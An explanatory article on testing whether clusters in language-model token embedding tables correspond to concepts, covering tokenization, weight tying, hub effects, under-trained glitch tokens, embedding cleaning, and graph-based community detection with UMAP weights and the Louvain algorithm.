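# Do clusters of token embeddings reflect concepts a language model uses? How to find the clusters and test them

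## What token embeddings are, and what it would take for a group of them to be a concept

Token embeddings are the vectors a language model stores for the units of text it can read, one per unit. Each vector is a list of a few hundred to several thousand numbers learned during training. Researchers who link every vector to its nearest neighbours and then split the resulting network into densely connected groups keep finding groups that look like human categories, such as years, first names, and places in one country. Concluding from these groups that the model has the concept of a year or a first name, and has it before it processes any sentence, involves several claims that need different evidence.

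### From a word to a vector

A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a symbol. Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, describes the tokenizer as the program that breaks a text into tokens and converts them into whole numbers, called token IDs. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens and their IDs. GPT-2, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use as a standard test subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Most common English words are a single token, but which token depends on capitalization and spacing. The programmer Simon Willison shows that "The" at the start of a sentence is token 464, while "the" with a space in front of it is token 262. Less common words are split into several tokens. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) gives the example of "Tokenization", which becomes tokens 30,642 and 1,634.

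In the sentence "She lives in Paris", the tokenizer turns "Paris", together with the space before it, into one ID. The model uses that ID as a row number in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per token, and copies out that row. In GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows and 768 columns, as Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows. That makes about 38.6 million numbers, or 31% of all the parameters in this version of the model. The surrounding words don't affect which row is copied, so "Paris" gets the same 768 numbers in a sentence about the Louvre and in one about Paris Hilton. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) explains that the table is worth studying because it consists of weights, so the relations among its rows do not depend on any particular input and affect everything the model processes.

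GPT-2 adds a vector for the token's position to the token's embedding and passes the sum through a stack of layers. In each layer, the vector at one position takes in information from earlier positions. The resulting vector, called a contextual representation, can end up very far from the original embedding. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) traced the prompt "the capital of France is" through a model. At each depth they compared the vector at the last position, "is", with the vectors for every token in the vocabulary at that same depth. At 12% of the way through the layers, the closest tokens were "capital", "city" and "currency". By 38% they included "London", "Madrid" and "Paris", and near 75% "Paris" dominated, even though the embedding of "is" has nothing to do with France.

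The model predicts the next token using a set of vectors called the output embeddings (or unembedding), one for each token. It takes the dot product of its final vector with each output embedding, and the higher the result, the higher the probability it assigns to that token. Some models are "tied", meaning that they use the same table for input and output embeddings. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 are tied, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 use two separate tables.

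Tying affects why tokens end up as neighbours. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. They fitted a linear map to align the tables and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The tied model's table scored 0.72 against the untied model's output table and 0.53 against its input table. So two tokens in a tied model may be neighbours mostly because the model predicts them in similar contexts, and less because it treats them alike when it reads them.

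### Neighbours, communities and where the idea came from

To build a neighbour graph, a researcher picks a number k and links each token to the k other tokens whose vectors lie closest to its own. A community is a set of tokens with more links among themselves, or heavier ones, than a stated baseline predicts, roughly like a circle of friends in a social network. The algorithm that looks for communities uses only the links, not the meanings of the tokens.

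Khatir and Reddy (2024), in *Concept Formation and Alignment in Language Models*, ran this procedure on ALBERT, a compact Google model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. One group contains 203 of the 206 whole numbers from 1816 to 2021, so it is close to a complete list of the years of the last two centuries. Other integers fell into separate groups, roughly by hundreds, and prices, fractions and percentages formed groups too.

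Many neighbourhoods are less tidy. Nalagatla and colleagues found that the closest tokens to "France" mix Paris and Rome with Spain, Germany and assorted French words. They needed a further clustering step to separate the capital ("Paris", "Parigi") from the peer countries ("Spain", "Italy"). *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that in a small BERT model, the top neighbours of "electricity" are "electrical", "electrified", "electrically" and "electrification". These words are a word family, but it is debatable whether they are also a concept.

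Word2vec, a shallow network from 2013, already gave words with similar meanings similar vectors, and clustering those vectors became routine. In 2023 researchers applied k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a preset number of clusters, to GPT-2's token embeddings and happened to find some anomalous tokens. In June 2024 Khatir and Reddy published their graph method, which doesn't need a preset number of clusters. They tried it on ALBERT, on the encoder-decoder model T5 and on GloVe, a set of pre-transformer word vectors. In February 2025 they and Kabra revised the paper as *Aligned at the Start*.

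### Three claims

Khatir and Reddy treat concepts as "mental representations of categories", which group things by shared features, and argue that a model's knowledge of concepts should show up in its embeddings. To show that a list of 203 years reflects a concept of "year" in this sense, one has to establish a structure claim, a category claim and a use claim.

The structure claim is that the groups are a stable feature of the embeddings and not a product of chance or of the method. It needs its own evidence because a community-detection algorithm will return communities for almost any input, including random vectors. The number of communities also depends heavily on the settings. When Khatir and Reddy lowered k in their analysis of ALBERT, the number rose from 8 at k = 100 to 133 at k = 75, 1,058 at k = 50 and 8,626 at k = 6, and none of these counts can be treated as the true number of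 groups. Evidence for the claim would come from comparing the results with a null model, meaning data built to lack the structure in question, and checking that the same groups come back under other settings and random seeds.

Even if the groups pass, they may not match categories people recognise, so the category claim, that they do, is separate. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect real structure. It defines a token community as a set of tokens that occur in similar contexts, and argues that clustering the learned embeddings should recover these sets if they are tight and well separated. But tokens that occur in similar contexts are not necessarily similar kinds of thing. For example, "hot" and "cold" are opposites but occur in much the same sentences.

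The number of groups also makes it hard to believe that people would recognise a category in each one. Nalagatla and colleagues kept a group only if it beat a null of the same size, and they extracted 37,327 groups from the embedding matrix of Mistral 7B. That is more than the roughly 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, which is possible because their method lets a token belong to several groups. Showing that a group matches a category people recognise requires an outside standard, such as a register of names or a set of human judgements, and a correction for the agreement expected by chance.

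Results also depend heavily on the question asked. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures the agreement between two groupings, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means the groupings are identical. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports an AMI of around 0.1 between token embeddings and human categories. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reports agreement significantly above chance for k-means clusters of language-model embeddings. These results are compatible, because agreement can be weak and still be above chance. Nalagatla and colleagues instead started with 50 hand-picked examples for each of 175 categories and looked for features of the embeddings that distinguished each category. On average across the categories, a member outscored a randomly chosen other token more than 99% of the time in all four models they tested. Overfitting probably explains some of this, because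 they seem to have used the same examples to choose the features and to score them. Still, the contrast makes sense, because a category can be easy to pick out using known examples even if a clustering algorithm wouldn't find it without them.

The use claim is that the model's computation depends on which group a token belongs to. A model has access to "Paris" only through its embedding, so it has to use that embedding. But the embedding also holds whatever distinguishes Paris from Rome, and the model might use only those differences. Kozlowski and colleagues shifted individual word vectors in Gemma 3 models, for instance moving "winter" towards "beautiful", and found that the models' answers on related scales, such as whether a word is more "kind" or more "cruel", shifted too. This shows that a word's position affects the models' answers, but the experiment involved no group boundaries,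 so it doesn't show that the models use groups.

A model can contain information that it doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a representation can contain "leftover" information that later computation never accesses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties that people tend to merge: an internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for a goal, it may be in a format that other parts of the system could read, and the system may actually use it. For example, the brain of a rat in a maze may carry detailed, readable information about the texture of the walls that has no bearing on finding the food. A state can even be both useful and readable and still play no causal role.

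Probing means training a small classifier to read some property off a model's internal vectors. The standard complaint is that it shows what information the vectors contain, not whether the model uses that information. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this point and adds that interventions can sometimes fill the gap. Clustering has the same limitation. An intervention, such as altering the vectors of a whole group and observing how the outputs change, can provide evidence about whether the model uses the group.

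Philosophers disagree about how specific such a test has to be. Jacqueline Harding requires that the system use the information for a particular task, so a group could count as a representation for one task but not for another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation much less general, and so less explanatory. Either way, the use claim does not depend on the category claim, because a model could rely on groups that no person would think to name.

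### What more the word "concept" may demand

Someone could accept all three claims and still hesitate to call a group a concept, partly because a concept should carry over to new contexts, and a list of isolated tokens can't show whether it does. Nalagatla and colleagues tested this. They fed tokens to a model one at a time, derived a feature for each concept from the model's hidden states, and then looked for the same features in ordinary text. A token that belonged to the concept scored higher than one that did not 82–96% of the time, depending on the model. This is decent evidence that concepts carry over, but the features came from states the model computed from single tokens, not directly from the embedding table.

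A concept should also stay the same when the wording changes. We can't test this on a single token's embedding, because that embedding is fixed, but we can check whether different forms of the same word fall in the same group. T5's vocabulary has 4,328 words that appear with different capitalisation, and Khatir and Reddy found that 80% of the tokens involved shared a community at k = 6 and 85% at k = 25.

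Deeper in the model, the components that represent a concept most consistently across wordings may not be the ones that most affect the model's answers. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, gave models examples of relations such as "opposite of" in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They ranked the models' attention heads, the components that move information between positions, by how much each head pushed the model towards the right answer, and separately by how consistently its output encoded the relation across formats. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, no head was in the top 20 of both rankings. Adding the consistent heads' output to the model did steer its answers, but when the formats matched, the gains were smaller than with the heads from the first ranking. Showing that a concept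 is both stable and used therefore requires a test for each.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) suggests that a concept's stability lies in the relations among its context-dependent representations. Classical accounts in cognitive science instead treat a concept as a stable representation that people retrieve and then adjust to the context. If the paper is right, a token embedding, which is the same in every context, is at most raw material for a concept.

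Token-level groups do worst on ambiguous words. "Paris" is a city, a first name and a prince of Troy, but it has only one embedding, so a method that puts each token in exactly one community has to group it by one of those meanings. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which clusters tokens together with their contexts, finds the asterisk in separate regions depending on whether it means multiplication or marks italics, a split that no grouping of tokens alone could show. Context also helped in tests by Nalagatla and colleagues, where a concept's feature scored an ambiguous word higher in the matching sense than in the other sense in 69–83% of cases. Ambiguity also makes groups harder to score. ALBERT's "Carolina" was in a community of United States places, which seems right, but it counted as an error because the reference database listed it as a city in Brazil.

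The opposite problem is that many words have no row of their own. Kozlowski and colleagues had to drop 59 of the 360 words in their survey because they were not single tokens, even though most of the survey's words were everyday English. A tokenizer like GPT-2's splits words in other languages more often. In Willison's example, "The dog eats the apples" takes five tokens, one for each word, while the five-word Spanish version takes eight. A grouping of GPT-2's tokens will therefore contain whole English words but fragments of Spanish ones.

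## Choosing and cleaning the embeddings

Before building a neighbour graph, a researcher has to decide which embedding table to read, which rows to keep, how to measure distance, and whether to adjust the vectors. Each decision changes which tokens end up as neighbours, and a poor one can produce tidy groups that reflect how training works more than what the tokens mean.

### Input or output table

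In an untied model, the input and output tables give quite different graphs. Lopardo and colleagues compared each token's ten nearest neighbours in the two tables and found that only 45.5% were the same in the untied OLMo-1B and 36.6% in Qwen3-8B. A community found in one table may therefore be missing from the other. The input table is the natural choice for studying what a model reads, and the output table for what it predicts. The input table also suits the use claim better, because changing one of its rows changes how the model reads a token but not how it scores that token as a prediction.

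A tied model has only one table, so there is no such choice to make. That table resembles an output table, and its nearest neighbours do too. Tied OLMo-1B shares 73.3% of its nearest neighbours with the untied model's output table and 49.6% with the untied model's input table. The gap is larger when Qwen3-4B, which is tied, is compared with Qwen3-8B (71.0% against 36.6%), but small when GPT-Neo is compared with Pythia, two other model families (40.8% against 37.2%). The resemblance seems to arise early in training. When Lopardo and colleagues trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, about 70% of the correction signal reaching the shared table in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side.

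Input tables also change slowly during training. After 20,000 steps, the input vectors of the untied OLMo-1B still had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with their random starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output vectors. Neighbours in an early checkpoint's input table may therefore be partly random.

Differences between tied and untied embedding tables can also look like effects of model size. Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters are tied, while those from 8 billion up are untied. Comparing the input embeddings of a small and a large Qwen3 model therefore means comparing a table that is close to an output table with one used only for input.

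### Whole vocabulary or whole words

Many tokens in a vocabulary are not words. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges a common pair of neighbouring units into a new token and keeps the old ones, so odd fragments can remain. GPT-2 has the token " TheNitrome" because it was an intermediate step in building " TheNitromeFan", a username. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "rastructure", a step towards "Infrastructure" in the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B.

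In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) describe three more kinds of non-word: pieces of characters that cannot be displayed alone, control tokens such as the marker for the start of a text, and "unreachable" tokens, which the tokenizer never produces. To find the unreachable ones, they turn each token into text, tokenize that text and check whether they get the same ID back. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens failed this test.

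If all these rows stay in, some communities will consist of bytes and fragments, which will also take up places in the neighbour lists of ordinary words. Keeping only whole words makes the groups easier to read and score. McCormick (2025) filters out fragments for this reason when looking up the tokens closest to a model's internal vectors. But in a vocabulary built mainly from English text, this filter removes most of the tokens that other languages have. It seems best to drop unreachable tokens in every run and to treat the whole-word restriction as a second analysis. Either filter has to be applied before building the graph, because removing a token frees a place in every neighbour list that contained it.

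### The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens

*SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) is the best-known warning about skipping this cleaning. Rumbelow and Watkins ran k-means on the token embeddings of GPT-2 and of GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. Most of the clusters were coherent, or nearly so. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token nearest to its centre, the average of its members' embeddings. One would expect this token to be a typical member, such as a common first name in a cluster of first names.

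The same few strings kept turning up as the tokens nearest to the centres of unrelated clusters: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitrome", "embedreportprint" and assorted control characters. They rarely belonged to those clusters. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that these tokens lay nearest to the centre of the whole vocabulary, the average of all 50,257 vectors. This was true in GPT2-small and GPT-J. In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, the anomalous tokens tended to lie farthest from the centre, and the nearest tokens were common ones such as " It" and " That".

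They then tested whether the models could repeat the strings. Each prompt showed three examples of a string followed by a copy of itself, then gave a new string for the model to copy. They used 85 anomalous tokens and, for comparison, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| | GPT2-small | GPT2-xl | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied embeddings | yes | yes | no |
| Average distance of a token from the overall centre | 3.39 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
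| Distance of the most extreme anomalous tokens | about 1.5 | about 3.3 | about 0.06 |
| Anomalous tokens repeated, of 85 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| English words repeated, of 100 | 82 | 98 | 100 |
| Nonsense strings repeated, of 100 | 89 | 94 | 100 |

The nonsense strings rule out the simplest explanation, that the models fail on any unfamiliar text. The model receives a nonsense string as several familiar tokens, but it receives " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token that may never have appeared in its training data. Rumbelow and Watkins also suggested that being close to the centre makes a token harder to repeat. They based this on GPT2-xl doing best, but three models are weak evidence, especially as they differ in size, training data and weight tying.

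The most likely reason these tokens were in such odd places is that the models hardly saw them in training. Developers often build a tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model, so a username can appear often enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but almost never appear in the training data. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that the vectors for such tokens stay close to their random starting values, and that different starting values might explain why the tokens' positions differ between models.

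A reader who trains models for interpretability research expected the clustering results to be an artefact of GPT-2's training that would not carry over to untied models. A model scores every token at every step, including tokens that never appear in the training text, so training keeps adjusting the output vectors of those tokens to lower their scores. A tied model uses the same vectors for input and output, so its input vectors change too. Another reader pointed out that GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer and is untied.

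Tying can't be necessary for the anomalous tokens to gather at the centre, because they also do so in GPT-J, which is untied. Tying can't fully explain the results for GPT-2 either, since GPT2-small and GPT2-xl are both tied but show opposite patterns. It does change how training affects unseen tokens, which get many similar corrections in a tied table but almost none in an untied input table.

Rumbelow and Watkins also got similar lists of nearest tokens for almost any token they looked up, with the anomalous ones near the top. A reader posting as justin_dan identified this as a hub effect, in which a token near the centre keeps appearing as a neighbour of other tokens. The hub effect doesn't explain why " SolidGoldMagikarp" was near the centre, so we still need the account based on training.

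### Why high-dimensional data has hubs

On a flat surface, a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most six others. In hundreds of dimensions, this limit is far higher. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) showed that as the number of dimensions grows, a few points, called hubs, appear in very many neighbour lists, while many points appear in none. Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data or of a cluster within it.

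An idealised example shows why. Suppose we draw 50,000 points in 768 dimensions, the number in GPT2-small's embeddings, from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every dimension. For a point at distance r from the centre, the expected squared distance to a random other point is r² + 768. Across the points, r² averages 768 with a standard deviation of about 39. The expected squared distance is therefore 1,536 for a typical point and about 1,458 for a somewhat central point, with an r² two standard deviations below average.

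That 5% advantage matters because, as *Mapping the semantic void* notes, distances from any reference point in such a space fall in a narrow band. Here, squared distances from a typical point have a standard deviation of only about 68, so the central point's advantage of 78 is more than one standard deviation. Nearest neighbours come from the extreme low end of the distribution, where a shift of that size has a large effect. The central point should appear in roughly a hundred times as many top-ten lists as the typical one. Real embeddings are less uniform and effectively have fewer dimensions, so the exact figure won't carry over, but central points should still appear in more lists than typical ones.

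In a neighbour graph, a hub connects unrelated tokens. If " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a neighbour of both "Tuesday" and "Norway", it creates a short path between weekdays and countries, and enough such paths can make a community algorithm merge the two groups. Hubs also push out real neighbours, because each token's list has only k places. Signs of hubs might include one huge, mixed community or the same token in many unrelated lists.

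For each token x, let N(x) be the number of other tokens that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Hubs are tokens with a very high N. The average of N is always k, so only the spread is informative. A standard summary is the skewness, which is the average of (N − k)³ divided by the cube of N's standard deviation. It is near 0 for a symmetric distribution and large and positive when a few tokens appear in far more neighbour lists than the rest. With 50,000 tokens and k = 10, the lists have 500,000 entries in total, so a token with N = 5,000 takes up 1% of them. It also helps to read the 50 tokens with the highest N and to count those with N = 0, which appear in no other token's list.

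### Distance, centring and length

Euclidean distance depends on both the direction and the length of the vectors, while cosine similarity depends only on direction. If all vectors are scaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Normalising the lengths and then using Euclidean distance therefore gives the same nearest neighbours as using cosine similarity.

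The length of a token's vector often reflects how common the token is. In a plot by Lopardo and colleagues for OLMo-1B with tied embeddings after 10,000 training steps, vectors get longer as tokens get more common, up to about 10,000 occurrences, and then get shorter again. Euclidean neighbours in such a table may therefore be similar in frequency rather than meaning, and this possibility needs its own test. If the vectors in a cluster have similar lengths but the tokens have no obvious connection, frequency is a likely reason they were grouped.

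Euclidean distance also puts the most central of GPT-J's anomalous tokens in an extremely tight cluster, although they share only a lack of training. These tokens lie about 0.06 from the overall centre, so no two of them can be more than about 0.13 apart. An ordinary token lies about 1.0 from the centre.

Cosine similarity has its own problem when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, which researchers call anisotropy. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared mean vector of length 1 and an individual part of length 1, all at right angles to each other. Two unrelated tokens then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 instead of 0. If one token instead has almost no individual part, its similarity to every other token is about 0.71, so it becomes a hub.

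Subtracting the mean vector from every row, called centring, removes the part the rows share. When the token vectors of GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3, are compared by dot product, the longest vector scores highest against every token. Subtracting the mean makes the table look normal. A quick test is the average cosine similarity of random pairs of tokens. If it is well above 0, the table needs centring. Lopardo and colleagues cite evidence from Machina and Mercer (2024) that the untied Pythia models are less anisotropic than tied ones, so the need for centring probably varies with tying.

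Unusual vectors may also dominate comparisons in GPT2-small's embedding table. *a mechanistic explanation for solidgoldmagikarp like tokens* reports a search for tokens whose vectors have a higher dot product with some other token's vector than with themselves. For most of the tokens it found, the highest dot product was with the same fragment, " pione". The author later warned that a bug in the code changes the post's conclusions, so the list needs checking before use.

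Centring should come before normalising, because subtracting a mean from unit vectors makes their lengths unequal again. Under-trained tokens should be removed before either step. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" has a length of about 0.06 after centring, and normalising scales it up about sixteen-fold to unit length. Its direction is more or less arbitrary, so its neighbours are too.

A more drastic step is to remove the dominant directions, the few along which the vectors vary most. This is usually done because these directions often reflect how often tokens occur instead of what they mean, but they can also contain real groups. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of the strongest directions of the output table correspond to clusters of ethically troubling vocabulary, apparently because the training data contained a lot of it. Removing those directions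 would have hidden the clusters. It is safer to read the tokens at both ends of a direction before removing it, and to check afterwards that easy groups such as years and weekdays still form clusters.

### Finding under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo's method for finding under-trained tokens depends on whether the model ties its input and output embeddings. In an untied model, a token that never appears in training gets no corrections to its input vector. If training includes weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights a little at each step, the vector drifts towards zero. Otherwise it stays at its starting value, which is usually small. So one can sort the input vectors by length and look at the shortest.

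For tied models, the method starts from reference tokens that almost certainly never appeared in training. These can be placeholders reserved for later use, spare rows beyond the end of the vocabulary (GPT-J, though untied, has 143), or the byte values F5 to FF, which valid UTF-8 text never contains. Training pushes the output vectors of all unseen tokens in a similar direction, so the next step is to average the reference vectors and rank every other token by its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from that average. The closest tokens are suspected of being unseen too. *MUTANT* (2025) describes a cleaner version for people who train their own model, who can add a few dummy tokens that never occur in the data and use those as the reference.

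Neither ranking supplies a cut-off, so Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. On OLMo v1.7, an open model with public training data, they confirmed 175 of 993 candidates, while testing almost the whole vocabulary of 49,575 tokens confirmed only 191. The rankings also correlated closely with how often each token occurred in the training data.

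The number of bad tokens varies a lot between models. Land and Bartolo confirmed 67 in GPT-2 XL, 200 in GPT-J, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B, but only 10 in GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Each model therefore needs its own list of bad tokens, even if it shares a vocabulary with another model.

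Vector length can be misleading if weight decay works in an unusual way. In Pythia and GPT-NeoX, weight decay affects only the vectors used at each training step, so unseen tokens keep short but clearly nonzero vectors. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output vectors instead.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) looks for glitch tokens, which a model handles badly, using almost the same method that others use to find concepts. Its tool, GlitchHunter, links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, splits the graph into clusters with the Leiden algorithm and tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster. It keeps only the clusters that contain failures and repeats the process on them. Across eight open models, about 99% of the tokens it flagged were real failures, and it found 63% of all failures. A dense cluster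 in an embedding graph can therefore consist of tokens that have nothing in common except that the model handles them badly.

Later detectors use more than the embedding table. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), GlitchProber checks for unusual attention patterns and activity in the middle layers, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's predictions very uncertain.

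These tools also use a broader definition of a glitch token. Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This definition covers 17.17% of the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B and 11.86% of that of Qwen3.8-27B. Land and Bartolo's 556 tokens are about 0.4% of the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B, which is the same size as that of Llama 3.1 8B. A model can miscount the letters of a word it otherwise uses correctly, so removing every token that meets the broader definition would discard a lot of good data. Land and Bartolo's narrower definition is better for deciding which tokens to remove before clustering.

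### A checklist before clustering

1. Record whether the model is tied, and choose the input or output table to suit the question.
2. Remove control tokens, pieces of characters and tokens that fail the re-tokenizing test.
3. Rank the rest by vector length (untied) or by distance from known unused tokens (tied), confirm the suspects by prompting, and remove those that fail.
4. Decide whether to keep fragments, and if in doubt run the analysis both ways.
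5. Compute the average cosine similarity of random pairs. If it is well above 0, subtract the mean, and only then normalise the lengths.
6. Leave dominant directions in unless reading their tokens gives a reason to remove them.
7. Count how many neighbour lists each token appears in, and read the top 50.
8. Report the size of the vocabulary before and after cleaning, and keep the list of removed tokens.

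## Building the neighbour graph and finding communities

With a cleaned embedding table, a researcher can build the neighbour graph and divide it into groups. Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, do this in four steps:

1. For each token, find the k tokens closest to it by cosine distance.
2. Give each link a weight between 0 and 1, using a formula from UMAP, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions.
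3. Run the Louvain algorithm on the weighted graph to divide it into communities.
4. Lower k and repeat the first three steps inside each community.

The method uses six values of k: 100, 75, 50, 25, 12 and 6. It uses UMAP's graph but not its two-dimensional picture, because reducing dimensions can lose information.

### Weighting the links

To find nearest neighbours, the first step in building the graph, *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) uses a fast approximate search. It describes the search's errors as acceptable for making pictures, which are approximate anyway. But a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has only about 450 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare exactly in a few minutes at most. An exact search seems better here because it removes one source of random variation between runs.

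The weight of the link from token i to its neighbour j is

w(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where d(i, j) is the cosine distance between them. The other two quantities are specific to token i:

- ρᵢ (rho) is the smallest nonzero distance from i to any of its k neighbours.
- σᵢ (sigma) is whatever value makes the k weights from i add up to log₂(k).

Suppose k = 4 and a token's neighbours are at distances 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. Then ρ is 0.20, and the weights must add up to log₂(4) = 2. The nearest neighbour gets exp(0) = 1. The other distances exceed ρ by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, so if x is exp(−0.10/σ), their weights are x, x² and x³. These must add up to the remaining 1, which gives x ≈ 0.54 and σ ≈ 0.164. The four weights are about 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16.

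The weights depend only on the differences from ρ. If the distances were 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the weights would be the same, although every neighbour would be much less similar to the token. Dividing all the distances by ten wouldn't change the weights either. Khatir and colleagues want this behaviour because some regions of the embedding space are more crowded than others, and a fixed distance scale would give tokens in sparse regions almost no links. But every token gets at least one link of full weight, even if it isn't close to anything, so the graph can't show that a token is an outlier. This is another reason to remove under-trained tokens first.

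McInnes and colleagues chose log₂(k) because it worked well in their experiments, without a deeper justification. With this choice, the average link weakens as k grows, from about 0.43 at k = 6 to about 0.07 at k = 100.

These weights have a direction, because "Paris" can be among the nearest neighbours of "Versailles" without the reverse being true. Louvain, as used here, needs a single weight for each pair. Khatir and colleagues do not explain how they get it, but McInnes and colleagues combine the two weights, a and b, as a + b − ab. Weights of 0.54 and 0.30, for example, give about 0.68. If only one token lists the other as a neighbour, the pair keeps that one weight. A hub therefore stays linked to every token that lists it, including those it does not list.

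### Scoring a division

Louvain looks for a division of the graph with high modularity, the share of link weight inside groups minus the share expected from the nodes' degrees. For a weighted graph the formula is

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ [Aᵢⱼ − sᵢsⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j, sᵢ is the total weight of the links at i, and m is the total weight of the links in the graph. The last factor is 1 if i and j are in the same community and 0 otherwise, so only pairs inside a community count. The term sᵢsⱼ/2m is the weight we would expect between i and j if we placed links at random but kept each token's total link weight the same.

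Q is easier to calculate by hand as a sum over communities. Each community's term is the share of all link weight that lies inside it, minus the square of a second fraction, which is the sum of its members' total weights divided by 2m.

For example, suppose there are six tokens, A to F. A, B and C are all linked to one another, as are D, E and F, and one more link joins C to D. Every link has weight 1, so m = 7. Each triangle contains 3 of the 7 links, and the total link weights of its tokens are 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 7. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.179, and splitting the tokens into the two triangles gives a modularity of 0.357. Moving C into the other group lowers the modularity to 0.122. Putting all six tokens in one group gives 0, and putting each in its own group gives −0.173.

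The expected term penalises pairs of high-degree nodes more than other pairs, which tends to put hubs in different communities (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023, in a review also titled *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*). This may stop several hubs from collecting in one group, but it does not remove the false links between a hub and ordinary tokens.

### How Louvain works

Finding the division with the highest modularity is intractable for large graphs, so researchers use approximate methods. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced one of these, the Louvain method, in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. It repeats two phases.

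In the first phase, every node starts in its own community. The algorithm visits each node in turn and calculates how much Q would rise if the node joined each neighbouring community. It makes the move that raises Q most, if any move does, and repeats these passes until no single move raises Q. In the six-token example, Q would rise by 0.102 if A joined B and by 0.082 if A joined C, so A joins B. Q would then rise by 0.163 if C joined A and B but only by 0.051 if C joined D, so C joins A and B, completing the first triangle. The second triangle forms in much the same way.

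In the second phase, the algorithm shrinks each community to a single node. The weight of a link between two of these new nodes is the sum of the link weights between their members. The algorithm then repeats the first phase on the smaller graph. The example now has two nodes, and merging them would lower Q from 0.357 to 0, so the algorithm stops.

The result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes, which most implementations choose at random. In early tests, Blondel et al. found that the order had little effect on the modularity reached. But two divisions with nearly the same modularity can still group many tokens differently, so the random seed should be recorded.

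### How many communities?

The table shows how many communities Khatir and colleagues found at each k, with the average number of tokens per community in brackets. The averages assume that every token is in exactly one community at each k. GloVe is restricted to the words it shares with ALBERT.

| k | ALBERT (30,000 tokens) | T5 (32,000) | GloVe (25,869) | Llama-3 (128,256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
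| 100 | 8 (3,750) | 1 (32,000) | 9 (2,874) | 7 (18,322) |
| 75 | 133 (226) | 115 (278) | 207 (125) | 23 (5,576) |
| 50 | 1,058 (28) | 1,203 (27) | 1,157 (22) | 844 (152) |
| 25 | 4,442 (6.8) | 4,551 (7.0) | 3,521 (7.3) | 6,044 (21) |
| 12 | 7,718 (3.9) | 8,137 (3.9) | 6,237 (4.1) | 18,644 (6.9) |
| 6 | 8,626 (3.5) | 9,407 (3.4) | 7,200 (3.6) | 32,535 (3.9) |

At k = 6, Llama-3 has more communities than ALBERT has tokens. But the average community has between 3.4 and 3.9 tokens in all four models, even though they differ a lot in architecture, training data and vocabulary. This suggests that the method largely determines the size of the smallest groups. McInnes and colleagues warn of a related problem with UMAP. When they applied it with a small k to points scattered at random in a cube, the picture showed structure that wasn't there.

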